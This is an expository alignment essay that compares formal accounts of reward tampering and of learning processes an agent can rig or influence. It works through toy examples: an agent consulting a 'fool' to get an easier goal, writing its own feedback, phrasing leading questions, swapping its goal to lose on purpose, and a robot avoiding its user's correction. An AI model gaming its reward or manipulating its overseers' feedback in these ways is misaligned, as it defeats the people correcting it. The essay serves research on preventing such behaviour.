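An agent that considers only its next reward would not visit the fool, because the visit gives no reward at that step and an attempt at a diamond gives 0.25. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher David Lindner describes a training method that relies on this. It doesn't pass future rewards back to the current action, so the agent gets no credit for tampering now to make reward easier later. Lindner grants that the agent may still seek approval by bad means within a single step. Ward, Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about social media in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*. A user reads a post before deciding whether to "like" it, so a system trained to get likes has an incentive to play on the user's emotions even if the interaction ends there, though the effect is stronger in longer interactions.

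The argument also fails if the reward model ignores the feedback, because the implemented reward function then stays the same whatever the fool says. But the user then can't correct the agent either. A reward model that uses only the first answer would be a workable compromise in this example, because the expert speaks first, but in other cases the agent may still gain by choosing whom to ask. The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example follows this rule, settling on a career as soon as either parent answers. If the child knows that one parent will say "banker" and the other "doctor", it can earn 10 rather than 1 by choosing which parent to ask.

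A third option is to collect all the feedback before the agent acts and then freeze the reward function, so that the agent can't tamper with the data. The room that Shah and colleagues' robot learned from was safe for this reason. The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper models only agents that learn during deployment. It suggests that many of its results should carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but it doesn't work out the details. A serious drawback of freezing the reward function is that any mistakes in it remain. Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping a person involved allows such mistakes to be corrected as the agent discovers ways to exploit them.

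Finally, the agent may have nothing to gain because no available reward function is easier than the one it has. If it could find diamonds as reliably as rocks, it would earn 2 by following the expert and only 1 by asking the fool first. A reward function is easier if the agent can expect more reward under it, which depends on the scale of the rewards as well as the difficulty of the task. If each diamond earned 4 instead of 1, an attempt to find one would earn 1 on average, the same as a rock, and the agent would gain nothing by visiting the fool, however long the episode. But to set the scale correctly, the designer has to know how often the agent will succeed. This is hard to know for a more complicated task, especially if the agent's skills are still improving.

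### Ratings, questions and feeds

Everitt and Hutter's other cases of feedback tampering also work through the data, but they differ in how much the user still contributes.

An agent that finds a way to submit feedback to itself can enter whatever ratings lead to the easiest reward function. No user is needed, and the intended reward function has no influence on the ratings. The agent's action affects the data through the state, for instance the state of the computer that stores the ratings. The 2021 revision includes a similar case, in which an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update to replace its reward function with one that is always at its maximum. If the update is simply a new reward function, there are no data for a reward model to interpret, and the direct route to Θ describes the case better.

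With a leading question, the user does answer, and the answer may still depend on what the user wants. It also depends on the wording. The wording doesn't have to work every time for the agent to benefit. Suppose we replace the fool with a user who wants diamonds but says "rock" with probability q when the agent phrases the question in a certain way. If the user says "rock", the agent collects one and earns 1. Otherwise it tries for a diamond and earns 0.25 on average. Asking is therefore worth

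q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.75q,

which is more than the 0.5 from looking for diamonds twice as soon as q exceeds one third. A user who resisted the wording more often than not could still be worth asking.

One proposed remedy is to give the user an assistant that points out errors and warns of attempts at manipulation. In the example, this would lower q. Ward and colleagues argue that the incentive would remain, because the user's preferences still lie on a path from the agent's behaviour to the feedback. The agent also gains a reason to deceive the assistant.

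A feed that reshapes its users' tastes is the hardest case to classify. If the system trains a reward model on clicks, the influence runs through the data, because the feed changes the user, whose new clicks then change the reward function. If each click simply counts as reward, like a press of the approval button, the clicks are part of the state instead. The diagram also has no arrow into the intended reward function, so what the user wants is assumed to be fixed. One can keep that assumption by counting the new tastes as part of the state and the original wishes as the standard. But a person who has come to enjoy a new kind of music might reasonably object to being held to the old standard, and the diagram gives no basis for deciding which standard to use.

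It is also uncertain how often this happens. The 2021 revision cites a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more likes. It would count this as tampering by present-day systems if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms are intended to serve useful content. Ward and colleagues consider it unclear whether current systems are manipulative.

A small increase in what an agent can do can also give it influence over its data. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users to the secret parts of a forum if they are entitled to enter. The bot checks this by asking for a password. As long as it can only send that request, it can find out whether a user knows the password but can't change whether they do. Once it can send any message, it can earn more reward by telling every user the password and then letting them in.

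A reader of that post objected that knowing the password was always a poor measure of being authorised, which would make this a case of a badly chosen reward. The objection has some merit, but the measure was good while only authorised users knew the password, and the bot changed that. If the designers had stated that condition, Everitt and Hutter's definition would count the bot's messages as tampering.

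### From three kinds of tampering to two

The 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper treated feedback tampering as a separate problem. The 2021 revision counts both hacking the program and manipulating feedback as tampering with the reward function, because both change the implemented reward function in ways the user doesn't want. It still treats input tampering separately.

An older paper, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, draws a similar line between an "easy" and a "hard" problem of wireheading, an older term for an agent's seizing control of its own reward. The easy problem is that agents that try to predict and maximise the reward they will receive have an incentive to hack whatever supplies it. Having the agent judge its plans with its current evaluation program can solve this. The hard problem remains if that program measures how much people like a plan, because the agent can often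 manipulate what people like. Protecting the program is therefore not enough. In the same way, an agent could leave the rule "the latest answer wins" untouched, apply it faithfully to every plan, and still go to the fool.

The revision merges the two kinds of tampering into one category, defined by the conditions under which the user expects the implemented reward function to come to match the intended one. These typically include that the agent leaves both the program and the feedback alone. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by causing any of the conditions to fail. A designer can apply this test to the self-written wireless update without deciding whether the update is data or code.

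The price is a less detailed diagram. The revision's basic model has no separate node for data. It describes each change in the implemented reward function with a single probability distribution,

P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, Θ*, S_t, A_t),

which covers the user's corrections and the agent's interference alike. In such a diagram, a visit to the expert and a visit to the fool look the same, since each is a state that affects the next reward function. With the data drawn separately, one can ask how far an answer depends on the user's wishes and how far on the agent's choice of whom to ask. The revision itself brings the data nodes back when it turns to agents that try to learn the intended reward function, because for those agents the quality of the evidence is what matters.

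## Learning processes that the agent cannot steer

The agent that visits the fool gains because its choice of adviser determines which reward function it ends up with. Armstrong and colleagues propose two conditions on the learning process meant to prevent this. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent can only discover facts that its actions do not determine. It is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot shift, on average, the reward function it learns. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still let the agent manipulate what it learns.

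### Histories, environments and learning processes

A history, as before, is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. After m steps it is

h_m = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 … a_m o_m,

and a history of length n is complete. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action after each history. The environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation, P(o | h_m a, μ), when the agent takes action a after history h_m. This probability may depend on the whole history, so an environment can respond to something the agent did long ago.

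The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior, ξ, which assigns a probability to every environment in a set M, and it updates by Bayes' rule:

P(μ | h_m, ξ) = P(h_m | μ) P(μ | ξ) / P(h_m | ξ).

Given a complete history h_n, the learning process ρ returns a probability for each reward function, P(R | h_n, ρ), and each reward function R returns a total reward, R(h_n). The value of a policy is then

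V(π) = Σ P(h_n | π, ξ) Σ P(R | h_n, ρ) R(h_n),

where the outer sum runs over complete histories and the inner one over reward functions. By affecting the history, the policy affects both which reward functions the agent learns and the scores they give.

This definition does not require ρ to learn anything. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 forum post that introduces the paper, gives the example of an AI that is supposed to find out whether people prefer cake or death. The AI instead writes down whichever is easier to supply and treats what it wrote as the truth. This counts as a learning process in the general sense, so a useful definition of proper learning has to exclude it.

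### Learning facts about the environment

In the general case, the causal graph has a path from the policy to the history and on to the reward function. Armstrong and colleagues would like the reward function to depend on the environment instead. They introduce η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, P(R | η, μ). The agent can't see μ directly, but its history is evidence about μ. A learning process ρ is uninfluenceable, given the prior ξ, if there is some η such that

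P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h_n, ξ)

for every reward function and every complete history, where the sum runs over environments. The history appears on the right-hand side only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent can choose how much evidence to collect, but it can't change what the evidence is about. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, expresses the same idea informally: the outcome depends only on an outside fact over which the agent has no control.

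An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong goal. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, the AI can consult two guards, one who always lies and one who tells the truth. If it immediately asks one of them at random and adopts the answer, it learns a fact about the world, which is what that guard says. The process is uninfluenceable by this definition, but it gives the wrong goal whenever the AI picks the liar.

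A more careful AI might adopt a guard's answer only once it is certain that guard is truthful, but this gives it an opportunity to manipulate the outcome. Suppose it is nearly certain which guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to maximise. It can put off the last check indefinitely, or use the delay to take control of the guard and force a different answer.

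### Conservation of expected evidence

The weaker condition comes from a basic property of probability. Suppose someone is about to observe either o or its opposite, and the result bears on a hypothesis H. The average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the present probability:

P(H | o) P(o) + P(H | not o) P(not o) = P(H).

An experiment may greatly change someone's confidence in a hypothesis, but they cannot expect it to raise their confidence on average. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence.

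Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied this rule to agents that learn values, requiring that no action change the expected probability that a given value is the correct one. He noted that the rule resembles the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says roughly that an agent that knows its future probability estimates should hold them now.

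In his example, an agent thinks "cake" and "death" are equally likely to be the right goal, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask which goal is right, it causes three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it has no idea what the answer would be, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, so it prefers not to ask. Its values stay evenly split until someone answers, even though it knows what the answer would be. Asking would therefore be certain to raise the probability of "cake" from one half to one, which the rule forbids.

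Armstrong distinguishes this from a simpler mistake, in which an agent judges its future actions by its present values. Arbital, an online encyclopedia, gives the example of a delivery robot that is 60 per cent confident its user wants an item delivered at home and plans by that estimate alone. The robot takes a detour around the restaurant where the user is having lunch, because the user might redirect it to the office, which its current estimate ranks lower. The formula for V prevents this mistake because it scores each history by the reward functions learned in that history, but the agent can still avoid an answer it can predict.

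To state the condition for reward functions, Armstrong and colleagues define the expectation of a learning process after a complete history:

e_ρ(h_n) = Σ P(R | h_n, ρ) R.

This is a weighted average of reward functions, and so is itself a reward function. An agent that is evenly split between two reward functions, and will learn nothing more, behaves exactly as if it were certain of their average, as *Probabilities, weights, sums* explains. The learning process is unriggable for ξ if, after every partial history h_m, the quantity

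Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) e_ρ(h_n)

is the same for every policy π. Here the sum runs over the complete histories that could follow.

An uninfluenceable process always meets this condition. If we average the agent's later beliefs about the environment over everything it might still observe, we get back its present beliefs. The expected probability of a reward function R is therefore

Σ P(μ | h_m, ξ) P(R | η, μ),

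which doesn't contain the policy.

In an unriggable learning process, the agent's actions can't change its average final belief about the reward function, but they can change how certain it ends up. Suppose the right reward function depends on how a coin has landed, and the agent hasn't seen the coin. It becomes certain of one function if it looks and stays evenly split if it doesn't, but the average probability it assigns to each function is one half either way. If the agent can turn the coin to heads by hand, however, it can raise the average probability of the heads function from one half to one, so the process is riggable.

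### The child and the parents under three priors

In Armstrong and colleagues' running example, the first answer the child hears settles its reward function as either the banker function, R_B, worth 10, or the doctor function, R_D, worth 1. In the simplest version, the child acts once, by asking either its mother or its father. The four possible environments are μ_BB, μ_BD, μ_DB and μ_DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The learning process stays the same, and whether the child can steer it depends on the prior over these environments.

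Suppose the child knows that its parents agree but not what they will say, so μ_BB and μ_DD each have probability 1/2. The process is uninfluenceable because we can let η assign R_B to μ_BB and R_D to μ_DD, and the child can learn which world it is in from either parent's answer.

Now suppose the parents answer independently, so all four environments have probability 1/4. Whichever parent the child asks, it has an even chance of hearing "banker". The expectation is (R_B + R_D)/2 either way, and the process is unriggable. But it is not uninfluenceable, which Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction:

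- Suppose a suitable η exists. If the mother says "banker", the child adopts R_B with certainty, and the environments still possible are μ_BB and μ_BD, which are equally likely. The average probability of R_B across them must therefore be 1, so η must give R_B probability 1 in both, including μ_BD.
- If the father says "doctor", the child adopts R_D with certainty, and the environments still possible are μ_DD and μ_BD. By the same reasoning, η must give R_D probability 1 in μ_BD.
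- Both can't be true, so no such η exists.

In μ_BD, there is no fact about which career is right until the child chooses whom to ask.

Finally, suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", so it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. The expected reward function is R_B if it asks the mother and R_D if it asks the father, so the process is riggable.

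More generally, the process is unriggable when μ_BD and μ_DB are equally likely, and uninfluenceable when neither is possible. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a follow-up post from 2021, points out that a process that is unriggable but influenceable is fragile. If the child finds a parent's diary before asking, the two probabilities will probably no longer match. Suppose the parents' answers are independent and the child learns from the mother's diary that she will say "banker". Asking her is now worth 10, while asking the father is worth 5.5 on average, so the child has reason to ask her. Because the definition covers every partial history, a process that allows such a discovery was never unriggable. If the parents always agree, the diary doesn't create this problem, because it changes what the child expects from both of them equally.

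### An agent that inverts its goal

An unriggable process can go badly wrong even without new information. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, where a coin toss will decide its side and its goal. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays White and is rewarded if White wins; if tails, it plays Black and receives the opposite reward. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without changing which side it plays.

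Suppose a coin toss assigns an agent to White on heads and Black on tails, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The chance that its goal is a White win is one half either way, because the swap only moves that goal from heads to tails. The process is therefore unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then does so.

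The average doesn't reveal this because it doesn't depend on which goal goes with which side. Armstrong had found the same weakness in his own condition in 2015. In a variant of the cake-or-death example, the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other. It doesn't yet know which is easy to make, but it will find out before it acts. By making whichever is easy, it expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it heard from a reliable source that the right goal is the hard one, it could expect only 1, so it avoids the source. Yet hearing this would leave cake and death equally likely to be right, so the average wouldn't change.

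Armstrong responded by strengthening the condition. Given any fact, the probability that a value is the correct one must be the same whatever the agent does. The chess agent fails this test because, given that the coin lands heads, the probability that White should win is 1 if the agent leaves the goals alone and 0 if it swaps them.

### When the two conditions coincide

Theorem 4 of Armstrong and colleagues is a partial converse, running from unriggable to uninfluenceable. If ρ is unriggable for ξ on M, there is another learning process ρ′, with a prior ξ′ on a set of environments M′, such that:

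- P(o | h_m a, ξ) = P(o | h_m a, ξ′) for every history, action and observation, so the agent expects to see the same things;
- e_ρ(h_n) = e_ρ′(h_n) for every complete history, so it ends up with the same average reward function;
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′ on M′.

Any given policy has the same value under the two processes, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. The larger set M′ can always be the set of all deterministic environments, in which each sequence of actions leads to fixed observations.

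*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates the theorem with a ghost that waits until the child has decided which parent to ask, then possesses that parent and gives its own opinion. From the child's point of view, the ghost is equivalent to two parents who always agree. The ghost's opinion alone determines the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. The child still has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, exactly as when the parents answer independently, and it can't tell the two situations apart because it only ever hears one answer.

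The proof uses a more general construction, which can produce odd reward functions. For the parents who answer independently, it keeps the original four environments and assigns (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D to μ_BB, the reverse to μ_DD, and an even mixture to the other two. If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in μ_BB or μ_BD, and the average of their reward functions is

½(3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + ½(1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B,

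as it should be. The odd functions never appear on their own, because the child never finds out exactly which environment it is in.

Sometimes the theorem holds only if we include impossible environments. Suppose both parents write down their answers in advance, and the child chooses whose to follow, then sees both answers. The child now knows the environment exactly, so the previous construction fails. Armstrong and colleagues have to add twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. The added environments cancel out, and the child's predictions stay the same.

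The theorem also applies to the chess agent. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the goals alone and tails if it swaps them, and White should win in both cases. In the other, the coin lands the opposite way and Black should win. With this prior, the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent sees heads and tails as often as before and still loses on purpose. The way an ordinary coin lands, however, doesn't depend on whether the agent swaps the goals. If the only possible worlds are "the coin will land heads" and "the coin will land tails", the process is influenceable. The stronger condition therefore protects against this kind of manipulation only if the set of environments is realistic.

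### Choosing what every reward function ranks lower

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse according to every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions:

| Action | Value under R_B | Value under R_D | Function the child adopts | Reward it receives |
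|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but it also makes R_D the function that determines the child's reward, which would then be only 1. So the child asks the mother and gets 9, even though the banker function would have given 10 for asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy π′ does so, compared with π, if

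R(h_n) > R(h′_n)

for every reward function R that the process could select, every history h_n possible under π and every history h′_n possible under π′. They prove that an optimal policy never does this if the process is unriggable. Theorem 7 connects the problem to riggability:

ρ is riggable ⇔ for some σ, the optimal policy for σ∘ρ sacrifices reward with certainty.

Here σ is an affine relabelling. It replaces each reward function with another and preserves weighted averages, without changing which histories lead to which label. Adding the penalty for asking the mother is one such relabelling. Without the penalty, the child loses nothing by asking her, because each reward function gives the same value whichever parent the child asks. A riggable process therefore doesn't always cause a sacrifice, but it would for some choice of reward functions.

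The word "certainty" matters because an agent can sensibly choose a policy that looks worse on average under each reward function. Suppose two functions are equally likely to be correct, and doing nothing is worth 0 under both. The agent can find out which is correct and then act on it, which is worth 1 under the correct function and −2 under the other. This policy averages −0.5 under each function, since half the time the agent pursues the other goal, but it always gets 1 under the correct function. *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier post, uses a similar case to explain why dominance on average is not the right test.

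In a comment on that post, a reader applied the idea to a robot deciding whether to give its user heroin or ask first. If it gives the heroin, the user looks ecstatic, and the robot learns a reward function worth 5 for giving the drug and 7 for asking. If it asks, the user says no, and the robot learns a function worth −1 for giving the drug and 1 for asking. Asking is better under both functions, but the robot gives the heroin because it compares the 5 for giving the drug under the first function with the 1 for asking under the second. The reader suggested having the robot choose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only afterwards. The reply was that this estimate also depends on the robot's own actions. A robot that planned several steps ahead by its current estimate could also behave like the delivery robot and avoid correction.

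### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested these predictions on a four-by-three grid. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money lies directly north and a stethoscope directly south. Reaching the money earns 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under R_D, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and stays evenly split between the two functions if it visits neither. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object, walks into a wall or has taken ten steps.

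The agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The state included the agent's position and its current belief about its reward function. The experiments ran each set-up 1,000 times and compared the standard agent with one that uses a counterfactual learning process, which is based on what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. The default policy was to go straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

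| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own valuation | Reward by the mother's standard | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
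| Always the same, but unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows from its prior what its mother will say, but the learning process takes her answer into account only after she gives it. The standard agent takes five turns to get the answer and collect the money, while the counterfactual agent goes straight north in one turn. Going north immediately would be better under both reward functions, so the standard agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

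When both parents would say "doctor", asking can only leave the agent with the less rewarding function. If it asks neither parent, it stays evenly split between the two functions and values the money at half of 10, minus 0.1 for the turn. The money is worth nothing by the mother's standard, so by that standard the agent has lost 0.1. The process is still riggable even though the parents agree, because the agent can stay uncertain by not asking.

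With independent answers, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. A round trip to him and on to an object takes three turns, against five for the mother. Half the time the parents agree, and the agent earns 5.2 on average. The other half, it pursues the wrong career and earns −0.3. This gives

½ × 5.2 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45.

The agent has no preference for either answer here, but it saves two turns by consulting the wrong person. That person's answer gives it the certainty it needs to pursue one goal, whether or not the answer is right.

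However, an agent can decline to ask without being manipulative. With independent answers, the counterfactual agent expects 5.0 if it consults the mother and 4.9 if it takes the money without asking. If she stood one square further away, the longer trip would reduce the first figure to 4.8, and the agent would do better not to ask. It would skip the question because the trip would lose more reward than the information would gain, and skipping it would have no effect on which career is right.

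These experiments show that a simple learner can find the predicted strategies by trial and error. They don't show how often the same problems arise in larger systems, since this grid is small enough to calculate the best policies by hand. The comparison also depends on the standard used to judge which career is right. If the father's answer defined the right career, the agent that asked him under the independent prior would be correct.

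### The cost of settling everything in advance

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An agent that can predict people's reactions can influence the changes they make. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to specify in advance how every possible answer bears on the reward function. They also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent", which is itself difficult.

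This is a serious limitation, because correcting mistakes was the reason to keep a person involved. The agent can't influence a goal that someone has already written down, but that goal can't include corrections that people think of later. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise process could be "almost unriggable" and easier to modify.

A small departure from unriggability can still matter if the rewards differ greatly. Suppose that in the gridworld the mother is 10 percentage points more likely than the father to say "banker". The rewards for the two careers differ by 9, so asking her gains the agent 0.9 on average. The longer walk reduces its reward by only 0.2, so the agent now goes to the mother because she is more likely to give it the easier goal.

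An uninfluenceable learning process also doesn't stop an agent from influencing people. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Koen Holtman objected that an agent with a fixed goal of making its teacher smile has an uninfluenceable learning process but may still drug the teacher.

A further difficulty arises if people's preferences change over time. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define a policy as influencing a person's reward function if it changes the probabilities of how that function develops, compared with an AI that does nothing. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' definition, which concerns what the agent learns, this one concerns what happens to the person.

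An assistant that can't influence its own goal can still act against its user's current preferences. Suppose an assistant always serves the preferences its user had at the start. Its actions can't change what those preferences were, so it can't influence its goal. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. The assistant encourages him to become one and keeps him in that life after his preferences have changed.

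Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious. One objective forbids any influence on how the user's preferences develop and otherwise serves the preferences the user has at each moment. In most of their examples, the only policy it allowed was to do nothing. Tutors and therapists help people partly by changing how they think, so a rule against all influence would also exclude much of the help people want.

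## How the two formalisms translate into each other

Armstrong and colleagues define their two conditions without dividing observations into data and states, so it isn't obvious how the conditions apply to Everitt and Hutter's agents. Armstrong worked out the connection in a May 2020 forum post, *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms*, where he converts one causal graph into the other step by step.

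### From one graph to the other

In the undivided graph, the environment μ has an arrow to every observation and the policy π has an arrow to every action. The probability distribution over the reward function R depends on the complete history and the learning process ρ. The final reward r depends on R and the history.

Armstrong's first change is to let R and ρ apply to partial histories, so that the agent can have a reward function and a reward at each step. Everitt and Hutter's agent receives a reward at every step, calculated with the reward function in use at that step. Without the change, Armstrong and colleagues score the whole history at the end, with the function the agent has finally learned. The results can differ if, in the example of the expert and the fool, the agent collects a rock and then visits the fool. Under Everitt and Hutter's rule it earns nothing, because "diamond"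 was still the latest answer when it picked up the rock. If we apply the final reward function to the whole history, it earns 1, because the fool's answer, "rock", makes the earlier rock count.

Extending ρ in this way can require the designer to make a further decision. Armstrong and colleagues show that if ρ is unriggable, its results for complete histories determine the average reward function for every shorter history, because averaging over the ways the shorter history could continue gives the same answer under every policy. If ρ is riggable, the answer depends on the policy. For example, the child who can choose its career by choosing whom to ask has no single average before it asks, so the designer has to specify separately which reward function applies until then.

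Armstrong splits each observation o_j into data D_j and a state S_j. The reward function at step j depends only on the data so far, and the reward depends only on that function and the states so far. This is slightly more general than Everitt and Hutter's graph, in which the reward depends on the current state alone. Actions affect the reward function and the reward only by changing which data and states come up. The intended reward function Θ* has an arrow only to the data.

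The two models now correspond as follows, where "lp" marks the learning-process model of Armstrong and colleagues and "rt" the reward-tampering model of Everitt and Hutter:

| Undivided model | Divided model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| o_j | (D_j, S_j) | What the agent receives at step j |
| ρ | The estimate P_rt(R given D_1, …, D_j) | Turns what the agent has received into probabilities of reward functions |
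| μ_lp | (μ_rt, Θ*) | Determines what the agent will receive after each action |

For the learning process, this means that

P_rt(R | D_1, …, D_j) = P_lp(R | D_1, …, D_j, ρ_j).

An environment in the undivided model corresponds to a pair of μ_rt and Θ* because the agent sees neither directly. To the agent, the user's wishes are another hidden fact that affects what it hears. In the example of the expert and the fool, Everitt and Hutter's model has one set of rules for the world and two possible values of Θ*. The undivided model has two environments, one in which the expert says "diamond" and one in which the expert says "rock". An agent expects the same answers and objects under either description, and if the latest answer overrides earlier ones, it has the same reason to visit the fool.

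The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper misreports one of Armstrong and colleagues' terms. It says they call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, but their word for that property is "unriggable", and they use "uninfluenceable" in a stricter sense. The error matters little in context, because Armstrong and colleagues confirm that the two designs that the sentence introduces, as the 2019 paper defined them, are uninfluenceable in the stricter sense. But taken as a definition, the sentence would also cover the chess agent that swaps its goals so that it can lose on purpose.

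### Where the user's wishes go

If the learning process is uninfluenceable, the reward function does not depend on the history. In the undivided graph, it depends on the environment μ_lp and the rule η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment. In the divided graph, the reward depends directly on Θ*, and the data are only evidence about Θ*. The pair (μ_lp, η) plays the same role as the pair (μ_rt, Θ*), since each determines both the observations and the reward function.

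The elements of the pairs don't match one to one. As Armstrong notes, μ_lp carries more information than μ_rt, and η carries less than Θ*. In the example, μ_rt covers how the world works (an attempt to get a rock always succeeds, and the fool always says "rock") but not what the user wants. μ_lp also covers what the expert will say, which reveals the user's wishes. η is then a rule for inferring those wishes from the environment: the user wants whichever the expert would name, diamonds or rocks. This rule is the same for both kinds of user, so it contains no information about which kind the agent is serving.

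We can also construct η from Θ*. Let R_θ be the reward function with parameter θ, and set

P(R_θ | η, μ_lp) = P(Θ* = θ | μ_lp).

The history depends on the user's wishes only through μ_lp, so someone who knew μ_lp would learn nothing more about Θ* from the history. Averaging the right-hand side over the environments that are still possible therefore gives the posterior probability of θ given the history, so an agent that learns Θ* by Bayes' rule meets the definition of uninfluenceable.

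However, the construction discards some information. Suppose we replace the expert with a second fool, so that the user's wishes no longer affect anything the agent could observe. The divided model still distinguishes a user who wants rocks from one who wants diamonds, and we can calculate the intended reward for each. The undivided model defines an environment by the observations it produces, so it has only one environment here, and η can only split the probability evenly. Because their formalism has no separate variable for what is right, Armstrong and colleagues had to choose a standard, the mother's answer, before they could call any result of their gridworld experiments wrong.

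### What the split excludes

Keeping Θ* separate makes the divided model more restrictive, because it cannot represent a reward function that scores the data themselves. An undivided reward function scores a complete history, including every answer in it. It could, for instance, reward a child for hearing the word "banker", whatever career the child then took up.

The divided model also has no arrow from actions to rewards. In one version of the career example, the action of asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The divided model can include this penalty only if the state records whom the child asked. The state in the example of the expert and the fool does record this, so a designer could add such a penalty there without changing the graph.

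The restriction on learning is more awkward. Everitt and Hutter's own Bayesian learner uses both the state and the data as evidence, so that it can discount the fool's answer. To fit this learner into Armstrong's graph, we have to add the speaker's name to the data.

These restrictions disappear if the designer copies enough of the state into the data and enough of the data into the state. At the extreme, the whole observation serves as both the data about the reward function and the state that the function evaluates.

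### The trivial split

Any learning process in Armstrong and colleagues' sense fits the divided graph if we set D_j = S_j = o_j and let each observation include a record of the agent's last action. Both the reward function and the reward then depend on everything the agent has observed. This translation always works, but it removes the distinction between data about the reward function and the states it evaluates.

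The cost shows up in a result from the 2021 revision about agents that try to maximise the intended reward and treat the data as evidence about it. Under three assumptions, such an agent has only one possible reason to influence the data, which is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The trivial split breaks all three:

| Assumption | Arrow it rules out | Why the trivial split restores the arrow |
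|---|---|---|
| The data don't affect the state | D_t → later states | The present state affects the next one, and the present state is now data |
| The user's wishes don't affect the state | Θ* → S_t | The wishes have to affect the data, which are now the state |
| The data don't affect the rewards | D_t → rewards | The rewards depend on the state, which is now data |

The designer could remove these arrows only by making the system useless. Without them, the state of the world at one step could not affect the state at the next, the agent could learn nothing from the data, and the reward could not depend on what happens.

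Suppose the agent has one action left and knows that the user wants diamonds. Suppose also that every reward function it considers adds 0.5 whenever someone says "rock". Trying for a diamond is worth 0.25 and visiting the fool is worth 0.5, so the agent visits the fool. It knows that the answer is worthless as evidence and visits only for the bonus. This is the right choice if the user enjoys hearing the word, but if the bonus is a mistake in the designer's list of possible reward functions, the agent is collecting answers that nobody wants.

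The learning process in this case is still uninfluenceable, because the visit doesn't change what the agent believes about the user. Armstrong and colleagues' guarantees don't depend on the split, so they still hold. For example, an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse under every reward function. The trivial split removes only the guarantee about the agent's reasons for influencing the data. Even without that guarantee, the agent may have no bad reason to influence them. If every reward function ignores the answers, the agent won't seek them for their own sake, but the graph can't show this.

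A designer could instead treat the data as a recorded copy of the state, with an arrow from the state to the copy. Two of the assumptions then hold, since the copy affects neither later states nor rewards. The remaining assumption still fails, because the copy can contain information about the user only if the user's wishes have already affected the state. The agent then has no reason to falsify the copy, but it may have other reasons to influence the user's actual answer, which is now part of the state.

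### Individual and average effects

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Ryan Carey, the first author of *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, suggested another way to understand the two conditions. Carey's guess was that uninfluenceability resembles a zero individual effect of the data on the reward function, and that the weaker condition resembles a zero average effect. (The comment says "riggability" for the weaker condition, but the comparison makes sense only for unriggability.)

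These terms come from the statistics of experiments. The individual effect of a drug is the difference between how a patient would do with it and without it. A drug that helps half of all patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, although it affects everyone. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (2014) traces the distinction to two statisticians. Fisher proposed testing whether a treatment has no effect on any individual, and Neyman proposed testing whether it has no effect on average. Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, just as an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable.

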